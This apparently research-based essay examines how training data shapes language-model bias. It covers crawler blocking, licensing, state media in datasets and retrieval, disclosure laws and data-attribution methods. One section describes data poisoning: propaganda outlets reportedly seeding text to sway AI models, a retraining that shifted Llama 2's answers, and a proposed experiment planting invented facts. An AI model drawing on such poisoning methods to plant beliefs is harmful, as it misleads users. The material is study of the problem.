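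Zhao and Berman think the most likely reason is that chatbots mentioned these publishers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. Six weeks seems quick for that, because blocking a crawler can't remove a newspaper from a model that has already learned about it. Some publishers let the crawlers back in during 2024. A publisher that loses readers by blocking and has no one to sell a licence to gains little from keeping its articles out of training data.

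### What blocking has done to training data

A robots.txt file shows which text a site allows a company to copy, but not which text the company trained on. The company might buy a licence, ignore the file or use an old copy of the text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training datasets.

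Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. If blocking changes training data, partisan sites should supply a growing share of it. They found that in FineWeb, the large collection of English web text from which FineWeb-Edu was drawn, the share from "hyperpartisan" sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025.

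They do not claim that blocking caused this rise, and its size is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, they compare the years before and after 2023 and report much larger increases of 54.6% for hyperpartisan sites on the left and 43.5% for those on the right.

"Hyperpartisan" also sounds more extreme than what they measured. They used the word for any site whose links on Twitter were shared overwhelmingly by registered Democrats or overwhelmingly by registered Republicans. The word pairs that set the left-leaning sites apart included "grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency, and "student" with "Yale". Some of these sites were therefore probably about science or university life, and training a model on more of them would not obviously make it more extreme.

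Training a model with and without the blocked sites would be a better test. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) describes such an experiment, which measured performance rather than bias. It reports that leaving out sites that had opted out made almost no difference to the general knowledge of models with 1.5 billion parameters, but that leaving out major publishers made models worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research. Researchers could give the same pairs of models a test of political opinions.

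Researchers could also test how bans on AI crawlers affect a larger model's answers. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers applied the bans retroactively. If a site had blocked AI crawlers, they removed its text even from copies that Common Crawl had made before the block. Researchers could train a second version with that text left in and compare the two models' answers.

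### Licences, settlements and the sources chatbots cite

A publisher that blocks crawlers can still sell access to the companies that run them. The *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. The *Guardian* made a deal with OpenAI in February 2025 that mostly concerns retrieval. According to Press Gazette, OpenAI pays to use *Guardian* journalism on ChatGPT, which can show short summaries and extracts with the newspaper's name attached.

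Licensing favours large publishers, whose archives are worth negotiating for, and AI companies rich enough to pay them. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, warned that licensing could sideline local and smaller publishers, as Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* reports. Longpre and colleagues worry that academic researchers could lose access to data too, because publishers who want to keep out commercial developers often also block Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, which researchers rely on.

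Copyright settlements have mainly compensated copyright holders for past copying. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement did not require Anthropic to retrain its models, so there is little reason to expect it to change their answers. It could affect later models by making unlicensed text more expensive to use, but nobody appears to have tested whether licences or settlements make models more or less biased.

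Some evidence suggests that licences affect which sources a chatbot cites. In IPPR research published in January 2026, the *Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the news, according to *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed*. The BBC, which has tried to stop AI companies using its content, did not appear. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* puts the *Telegraph* at 4%, GB News at 3% and the *Sun* at 1%, and quotes OpenAI as saying that it respects the BBC's choice.

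But the other chatbots' sources make the licence a less convincing explanation. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that the *Guardian* was also the most common source for Google's Gemini, appearing in 53% of answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used the BBC for 52.5% of news questions, and Perplexity used it for 36%, even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*).

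The *Guardian* is also free to read, while the *Telegraph* charges for most of its articles, so a chatbot's search might favour the *Guardian* even without a licensing deal. Comparing ChatGPT's citations before and after February 2025, with Gemini's as a control, would show how much the licence increased citations of the *Guardian*.

### Chinese state media in training

Governments that control the press can fill the web in their own language with text that favours them. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether this text changes what models say.

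The researchers first searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset, for five-word sequences found in articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, which was about 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. State media could therefore matter a good deal for questions about politics even though it is a small part of the data.

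Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had memorised the same material. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models supplied the second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

In an experiment, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining on state-coordinated articles. They asked the original and retrained models about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After as few as 6,400 articles, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The effect carried over to other languages and was largest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

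This is good evidence that state media can change a model's answers, but it does not show how much state media has changed the answers of commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the articles in concentrated form, after the rest of its pretraining. In CulturaX, there are about 60 other Chinese documents for each matching one, and commercial models also go through post-training. Researchers could get a more realistic estimate by pretraining several models from scratch with state media as 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% of their Chinese text, then giving them all the same post-training.

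The researchers also tested commercial models by asking them the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared the answers without knowing which was which, and rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions and with questions about Russia and North Korea. When members of the team repeated the tests on newer models, every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

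English is not a neutral standard, however. English-language journalists may be unusually critical of China, and a model trained on their articles would give harsher answers in English even if Chinese state media had no effect. Comparing a model's answers in the two languages therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from each source.

### The comparison of 37 countries

If media control has this effect generally, the effect should appear outside China too. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models described the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. The language made little difference where the press was free, and in some of those countries the answers in the local language were slightly less favourable.

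The comparison is only correlational and doesn't show whether state propaganda or missing criticism is responsible. Governments that control the press also delete hostile articles and frighten people out of writing them. A model trained on what remains could become more favourable to the government even if none of it was propaganda. The experiment with Llama 2 tested only the effect of adding text. To test the effect of censorship, researchers could remove articles critical of a government from a training dataset and replace them with articles on other subjects.

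Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers suspect the pattern is a by-product of how companies train models, not deliberate manipulation. They worry that governments will now try to produce it on purpose.

### How much state media the datasets contain

For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. The dataset, released in October 2026, separates outlets that a government controls, such as Russia's RT, from those with editorial independence, such as the BBC.

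Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers opting out of web crawlers. If they are right, the BBC and similar broadcasters have increased the share of pages from government-controlled outlets by protecting their own work from crawlers.

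The rise looks much smaller as a share of all English pages. The last two rows of the table are the total multiplied by each group's share.

| Share of all English pages (%) | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Government-controlled outlets | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Independent outlets | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Controlled outlets gained little, while independent ones almost disappeared. A model may still learn from private newspapers, which the dataset doesn't cover, but many of those block crawlers too.

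The classification also affects the trend. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and the organisation that assigns them had just moved the US agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. With 2022 labels, the controlled share rose from 33% to 82%.

State media is much more common in some smaller languages. It makes up 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and in each language more than half of the state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media also makes up 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters, so a high share isn't always a sign of propaganda.

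In Chinese, the share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two groups used different datasets and counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues had matched the text itself, so they could also find state articles that other websites had reprinted. A developer who removed only the official websites would probably leave many of the reprints in the data.

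### State media in retrieved answers

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model reads state media just before answering. They asked four models which country various disputed territories belong to, and gave them relevant articles. When the articles came from one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments often publish for foreign readers. When the models could read state media from all the countries in a dispute, their answers varied less between languages.

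State media made the models less accurate in 8 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in 2, whereas Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in 7 of 8. The comparison exaggerates Wikipedia's advantage because the researchers used Wikipedia to decide which answers were correct. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

The effect on real users depends on how often chatbots select such articles on their own. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared news outlets' share of AI citations with their share of web traffic. For questions in English, none of five AI systems showed a general preference for state-controlled outlets. In the typical country, those outlets' share of citations ranged from 0.50 times their share of traffic for Microsoft's Copilot to 0.99 times for Grok.

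The result was different for questions in a country's own language. AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. They cited state-controlled outlets 1.01 times as often as expected from those outlets' traffic, but commercial outlets only 0.61 times as often. The systems seem to have under-cited commercial outlets more than they over-cited state-controlled ones.

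Russia and China account for most of this effect. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and for China the figure was 2.5. A separate test that weighted ten countries equally found no significant preference for state-controlled outlets. The main result comes from only 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and Carragher and Carley suggest treating the findings about AI systems as hypotheses for further research.

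Citations also don't show what a model took from a page. A chatbot could cite a Russian state outlet to report that the Kremlin denies something. Researchers could measure how state-media pages found through search affect a chatbot's answers by asking the same questions several times, both with those pages and with other pages on the same events in their place. To measure the effect of training separately, they could switch search off and compare models trained with and without state media. The two effects might strengthen each other if a model that has learned a government's account of an event is more likely to rely on a page that repeats it.

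### Text written for AI systems to absorb

Some organisations now write text in the hope that AI systems will use it. Companies that want chatbots to cite their websites practise what marketers call generative engine optimisation, the successor to the business of getting websites to the top of search results. This practice mostly targets retrieval.

Governments may also be trying to influence the training data. Hendrix quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, who wrote that foreign propaganda outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to infect AI models with false claims. Sadeghi describes the outlets' aims but does not measure their success. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that in 2025 NewsGuard asked 11 leading models about known false claims and found false information in 28% of the answers. But the models could have picked up those claims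 from ordinary websites and social media, without any campaign aimed at AI.

The experiment with Llama 2 suggests that a campaign might not need many articles, since 6,400 were enough to change that model's answers. But the researchers trained the model directly on those articles. A propagandist's articles would first have to get past a developer's filters, including those that remove duplicates, and the rest of the training data could then dilute their effect.

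Researchers could measure how easily planted text reaches a model's answers by publishing harmless invented facts, such as the history of a fictional village festival, on new websites. Half of the sites would admit only training crawlers, and the other half would admit only retrieval crawlers and describe different festivals. If a later model knew about the first group of festivals with search switched off, it must have learned about them in training. If it could describe the second group only with search switched on, it had found them by retrieval. Varying the number of websites for each festival would show how much text a campaign needs to influence answers through training and through retrieval.

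## Whether the origins of training data can be documented

Researchers could count the state-media articles in FineWeb and CulturaX because anyone can download those datasets. For most commercial models, outsiders depend on whatever record of the training data the developers choose to publish or have to publish.

### What a provenance record holds

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset should come with a document like the ones electronics manufacturers supply with their components. The table lists the seven subjects a datasheet covers, with example entries for an invented dataset of 40,000 job applications to a hotel chain.

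| Subject | Specimen entry | What it could reveal | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The chain's head office wanted to automate shortlisting | Whose interests the data serves | Whether those interests skewed the data |
| Composition | 62% men, 38% women; ethnicity not recorded; label is "manager offered an interview" | That women are scarcer, and that the label is an opinion | Whether the managers were prejudiced |
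| Collection | Online form, in English only, 2016–2023 | Who could not easily apply | How those people would have done |
| Cleaning | Staff deleted applicants with a career gap of over two years | A rule likely to remove mothers and carers | How good the deleted applicants were |
| Uses | Hotel jobs only | That another employer should not use it | What users actually do with it |
| Distribution | Internal use; no outside access | Who can check the data | Any difference between groups |
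| Maintenance | Version 2, March 2024 | Whether a model used an outdated copy | Whether version 2 is less biased |

The entry on how the data was cleaned is especially valuable, because nobody could identify the deleted applicants from the finished file. A version number is useful because developers may keep training models on old copies of a dataset, as they did after ImageNet's maintainers removed the offensive categories.

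A datasheet cannot separate prejudice from a real difference between groups. If managers interviewed 30% of the men and 20% of the women, the datasheet could record the gap, but not whether it arose because the managers were unfair or because the men had more experience. A datasheet also leaves out most of the system's design, such as the cut-off score the employer later picks.

A datasheet can be completed only if someone knows the answers to its questions. The founder of the annotation company in Sofia did not know where her client's pictures of faces came from, so she could not have completed one for them.

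### Tracing datasets by hand

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, has tried to reconstruct missing records. For its first audit, published in 2023, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets, most of which developers use in post-training. They worked back from each dataset's download page to its creators' paper or code repository, then to the sources of the text. They noted the licence, creators, languages and sources at each step.

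Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and had error rates of more than 50%. The errors often made a dataset look freer to use than its creators had intended. In an extreme case, Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under the MIT licence, which lets people reuse material for almost any purpose.

The group's second audit, in 2024, covered nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of their content came from sources that restricted commercial use. The audit also found that the datasets' relative coverage of the world's languages and regions had barely improved since 2013, even though the number of languages had grown. Only this last finding bears on bias, and it came from the records of language and place, not from the licences.

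### How records disappear between dataset and application

Even a good record of where data came from is of little use if people who reuse the data don't pass it on. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 require people who redistribute a work to include the licence text and the owner's copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether they do. The researchers traced datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI data and models, to the models that listed them as training data, and then to programs on GitHub that used those models. They used a scanning tool to search the files of each dataset, model and program for licence texts and copyright notices.

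Of the 1,015 datasets whose publishers chose a permissive label, 96.5% lacked the required licence text, as did 95.8% of the 4,077 models. Only 2.3% of the datasets had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Missing licence text may be a small practical problem, since anyone can look up the MIT licence. A missing copyright notice is harder to replace because it names the owner, who may be the only person able to explain where the data came from.

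Where a dataset had both, 27.6% of the models trained on it kept its notice. This figure is based on only about 23 datasets (2.3% of 1,015). Only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a model that had both.

A second study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced how licences change across 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache-2.0 label and appears in 1,656 applications. That label does not show that, of the 21 training datasets the model lists, nine declare no licence and three have licences that require adaptations to keep the same terms.

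Licences with such "share-alike" terms carried over from dataset to application in 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. The 95.1% figure probably exaggerates how carefully people preserve permissive licences, because many programmers would choose one for their own work whatever the dataset's terms. The law is also unsettled on whether a model is an adaptation of its training data, so a changed licence label is not always a breach.

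Both studies could include only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models whose makers list their training data. The makers of the rest may keep better or worse records. The problem could be fairly easy to reduce, though, because a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model. ImageNet and the Pile are among the most widely used.

These figures show how well datasets are documented, not how biased they are. A model trained on St George's Hospital Medical School's admissions records would have marked down women even if the records had carried a perfect licence. Poor documentation may still contribute to bias indirectly, since people who drop a one-line copyright notice when they reuse a dataset may well also drop a warning that it contains few women. Neither study checked for such warnings.

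### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. The European Commission's AI Office issued a six-page template for this summary in July 2025. It covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, and how the company dealt with copyright restrictions and illegal content. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

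Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then searched more widely and found four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They graded each document against up to 242 criteria for transparency (whether the information was clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people could find and understand it).

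| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information. However, Microsoft had not called the document an AI Act summary, so the document that received the low grade may have had a different purpose.

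A summary can get a high grade without revealing much. Bria got an A for usefulness after reporting that it used only licensed data, about which the template has few questions. The researchers also could not check the summaries against the data. Some of the most useful information for understanding bias may be optional. SpeakLeash, for example, used a field for additional comments to explain which regions and languages its data covered.

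The search took place before the Commission could impose penalties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office's enforcement covers the training summaries.

Another part of the Act addresses bias more directly by requiring the training data of high-risk systems, such as those used in health care and criminal justice, to be "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. But the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

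### What California requires

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially updated since 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics. They include the data's sources or owners, its purpose, size and type, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, when it was collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data. None of the 12 expressly requires developers to say which groups of people or viewpoints the data covers.

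An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data. Legislators weakened this after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and vague terms, according to Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They also compared what three large companies published:

- OpenAI posted a short document naming broad sources, such as public data, data from partners and information from users.
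- Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, which says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information.
- Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic, including how it acquired and processed data.

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three was specific enough to change how companies handle training data. A list of broad sources, for example, would not show how much African American English OpenAI's filters had removed.

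xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law in December 2025, though it also posted a summary. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. One of its arguments concerns bias. The law's supporters said it would help people identify and reduce biases, and xAI argues that this makes it a regulation of viewpoints, which courts judge by a stricter standard, National Law Review reports. This seems a weak reading of a law that asks where data came from and not what opinions it contains. California's lawyers reply that the summaries state facts about a product and can help people assess where its biases might come from.

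A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undo other AI disclosure laws across the United States.

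### A fall in voluntary disclosure

Companies had become less open before either law could be enforced. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, including data sources, data workers' pay and the mix of languages. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

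The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But several companies that took part in both years lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Harder questions may explain some of the decline, though some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. IBM scored 95, so a company can reveal a great deal and still sell AI models, at least to business customers.

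### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues blame three mistakes for the weakness of disclosure laws.

They call the first the "specification gap", meaning that the information laws require can't achieve the laws' aims. To judge whether a dataset represents a population, an auditor needs the full data or a large random sample, and neither law requires companies to publish these. Even a perfectly representative dataset would not guarantee an unbiased model. Nor is such a dataset strictly necessary, since developers can give extra weight to scarce examples during training.

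The "enforcement gap" is that no one checks whether disclosures are complete and true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but regulators later gave up random testing. AI disclosures are harder to check, because a model's answers seldom prove what was or wasn't in its training data. California's penalties are also small, at up to $2,500 per violation. A developer who admits to using pirated books could face a far more expensive copyright case, so staying vague may be cheaper.

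Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem called the "impact gap". Few people would read a list of thousands of websites, and if every company trains on much the same web pages, customers have no alternative. Companies may also over-report to protect themselves. After US law required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it, because declaring it was less risky than leaving it out. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material offers similar protection and gives readers similarly little information.

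These are good reasons to expect little from the current summaries, but they don't show that documentation itself is pointless. Shen and colleagues want standard formats, a regulator with the money to check them, and disclosures aimed at journalists, academics and charities who can interpret them for the public.

### The case for secrecy and the example of open datasets

Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret. Choosing and mixing data takes expensive experiments, and a rival who knew the final mix could skip them. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what to collect. The argument is stronger for exact proportions and filtering methods than for the broad summaries that California requires. The state's lawyers say xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

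A confidential inspection could protect most secrets and still reveal some kinds of bias. Suppose a regulator draws 10,000 random documents from a company's training data and publishes only the results. A dialect that makes up 1% of the documents would appear about 100 times, give or take 20, which is precise enough to show it is rare. The regulator would have to draw the sample itself, because the company could choose flattering documents, and would also need a sample from before filtering to see what the filters removed.

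Some developers publish all their training data. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They rejected sources whose licence information they didn't trust. They used software to find web pages with Creative Commons licences, but a licence might cover only a photograph and not the article beside it, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They acknowledge that some mistakes probably remain, such as quotations from copyrighted books in government documents.

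Two models trained on this text, each with 7 billion parameters, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar training budgets. This shows that careful documentation is possible on a large scale, but not that a company could build a leading model this way, because the Llama models date from 2023 and today's best models are far more capable.

Using only public-domain and openly licensed text can also introduce bias. Books enter the public domain when their copyright expires, so many of those in the Common Pile date from before 1929. Other large sources include patents, court opinions and US government documents, whose authors are not representative of the public. A model trained on this text might learn attitudes that most people have since abandoned. Because the whole dataset is public, researchers could remove the old books, train a second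 model and measure the difference, which they could not do with only a published summary of the data.

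## Whether a bias can be traced to particular training data

Even a complete list of a model's training data would not show which documents made the model biased. The most direct way to find out is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the results. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define a document's contribution in this way:

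contribution = bias of the original model − bias of the model trained without the document

Measuring every document's contribution would require training a new model for each document, and the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was trained on 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). Random variation between training runs also makes a single document's effect hard to detect. Ten small Pythia models trained on the same text differed by up to 4 points on a stereotype test, probably far more than any single document could change. Researchers therefore use data attribution, which estimates how much particular examples contributed to what a model does.

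### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains the derivation. The loss, L, measures how wrong a model is on one example. Training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all n examples, and at that minimum the slope of the average loss is zero.

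Now give one training example a little extra weight, ε. This adds ε∇L(example) to the slope, where ∇L(example) is the gradient, a list showing how fast the loss on that example changes with each parameter. The parameters must shift until the slope is zero again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian, H, a table showing how fast the slope itself changes as the parameters move:

change in parameters ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

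H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, so a steeper curve means a smaller shift. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the effect on that test case, per unit of extra weight:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the influence is positive, the example makes the model worse on the test case. Removing the example is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so the test loss should fall by about influence/n.

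Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and gives every female job applicant the score θ. It learned from managers' ratings of five women, which were 2, 7, 7, 7 and 7, and its loss is the squared error. The best θ is the average, 6. A new applicant deserves an 8, so the test loss is (6 − 8)² = 4. For the rating of 2:

- ∇L(test) = 2 × (6 − 8) = −4
- ∇L(example) = 2 × (6 − 2) = 8
- H = 2, because the slope of a squared error rises by 2 for each point added to θ
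- influence = −(−4) × ½ × 8 = 16

Removing the rating should therefore lower the test loss by 16/5, or 3.2. Retraining without it gives an average of 7 and a test loss of 1, so the loss actually falls by 3. The estimate is slightly off because it treats a curve as a straight line.

For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it, for example by treating each layer of the model separately. The derivation assumes that training reached the single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. Anyone using the method needs the model's parameters and the training examples.

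Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, found a way to calculate the influence of training data exactly, by working backwards through every update in the training run. They fixed the model's starting parameters and the order of the data so chance could not affect the comparison. To test the method, they removed random 1% portions of the training data, retrained the model and compared its losses with the predicted ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the method ranked the results perfectly, and 0 would be no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

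These results show that attribution can be very accurate for a neural network. But only someone who can control and repeat the training run can use MAGIC, and developers may have to adjust the training procedure so that small changes in the data have predictable effects. The language-model test was on fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining.

### Following the training run

Another group of methods estimates what would have happened if developers had left an example out of one training update. This requires a log of the run, including which examples each step used.

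Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a basic error in these methods. The formulas assume a simple updating rule, but most developers now use AdamW, which carries momentum over from earlier updates and adjusts the step size for each parameter. The researchers corrected the formula and compared both versions with the results of retraining. The table gives some of the correlations. The learning rate controls the size of each update.

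| Model | Learning rate | Old formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction improved the estimates in every case, but some were still poor. In the first row, the correlation rose sixfold, calculated from unrounded values, but the estimates were still close to guesses.

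Errors also build up over the rest of the training run, so the estimates are least accurate for examples the model saw early. This is a serious problem for tracing stereotypes, because most of the rise in the smallest OLMo 2 model's stereotype score came in the first 7% of pretraining.

### Searching the training text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text for passages that match a model's answer word for word. It needs all of the training text, 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest OLMo 2 model, but not the model's parameters. An alphabetical index of the text lets the program find matches without reading all of it. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation.

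In a test on 98 conversations, a search took 4.5 seconds on average. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn that a document that matches the answer did not necessarily cause it.

Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke up a match, and in passages of more than 15 tokens the true source often no longer ranked first.

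Word-for-word search is poorly suited to finding the source of a bias. Like counts of nearby words, it doesn't distinguish pages that express a stereotype from pages that ridicule it, and it would miss pages that express the stereotype in other words. Gemma wrote that a woman had "subsequent health complications" but was more specific about a man with identical notes. That phrase may have matched many medical pages, none of which would explain the difference.

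### Training a model to report its sources

Developers can also build tracing into a model from the start. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets a tag and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to add the right tag to an answer whenever the prompt began with a special marker. On new questions from the same datasets, both models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. A separate, smaller model trained to sort finished answers by dataset did slightly better, at 98% and 99%.

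When the researchers turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, DebugLM still usually identified the right dataset. Methods that used only the answer did badly, because a single letter contains almost no clues.

But the datasets covered different subjects, including medical conversations and dangerous scientific knowledge, so a model could often choose the right tag by recognising the subject, whether or not the tagged dataset had shaped its answer. To test whether a dataset had shaped the answers, researchers would have to remove it and check whether the answers linked to its tag changed.

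Developers can also instruct DebugLM to refuse questions related to a particular dataset, which it did almost perfectly. This would be a drastic way to deal with a bias, because a model that refused every question about women's health would avoid giving women worse answers than men only by giving them no help with those questions.

### Whether the methods agree

Different methods of tracing a model's behavior to its training data often identify different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Some of the methods used gradients, while others compared the models' internal values or the wording or meaning of the documents. The results about which documents mattered were moderately similar among methods of the same kind, but had little in common across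 kinds. The comparison did not involve retraining, so it can't show which methods were right. An auditor who used only one method would have little reason to trust its list of documents.

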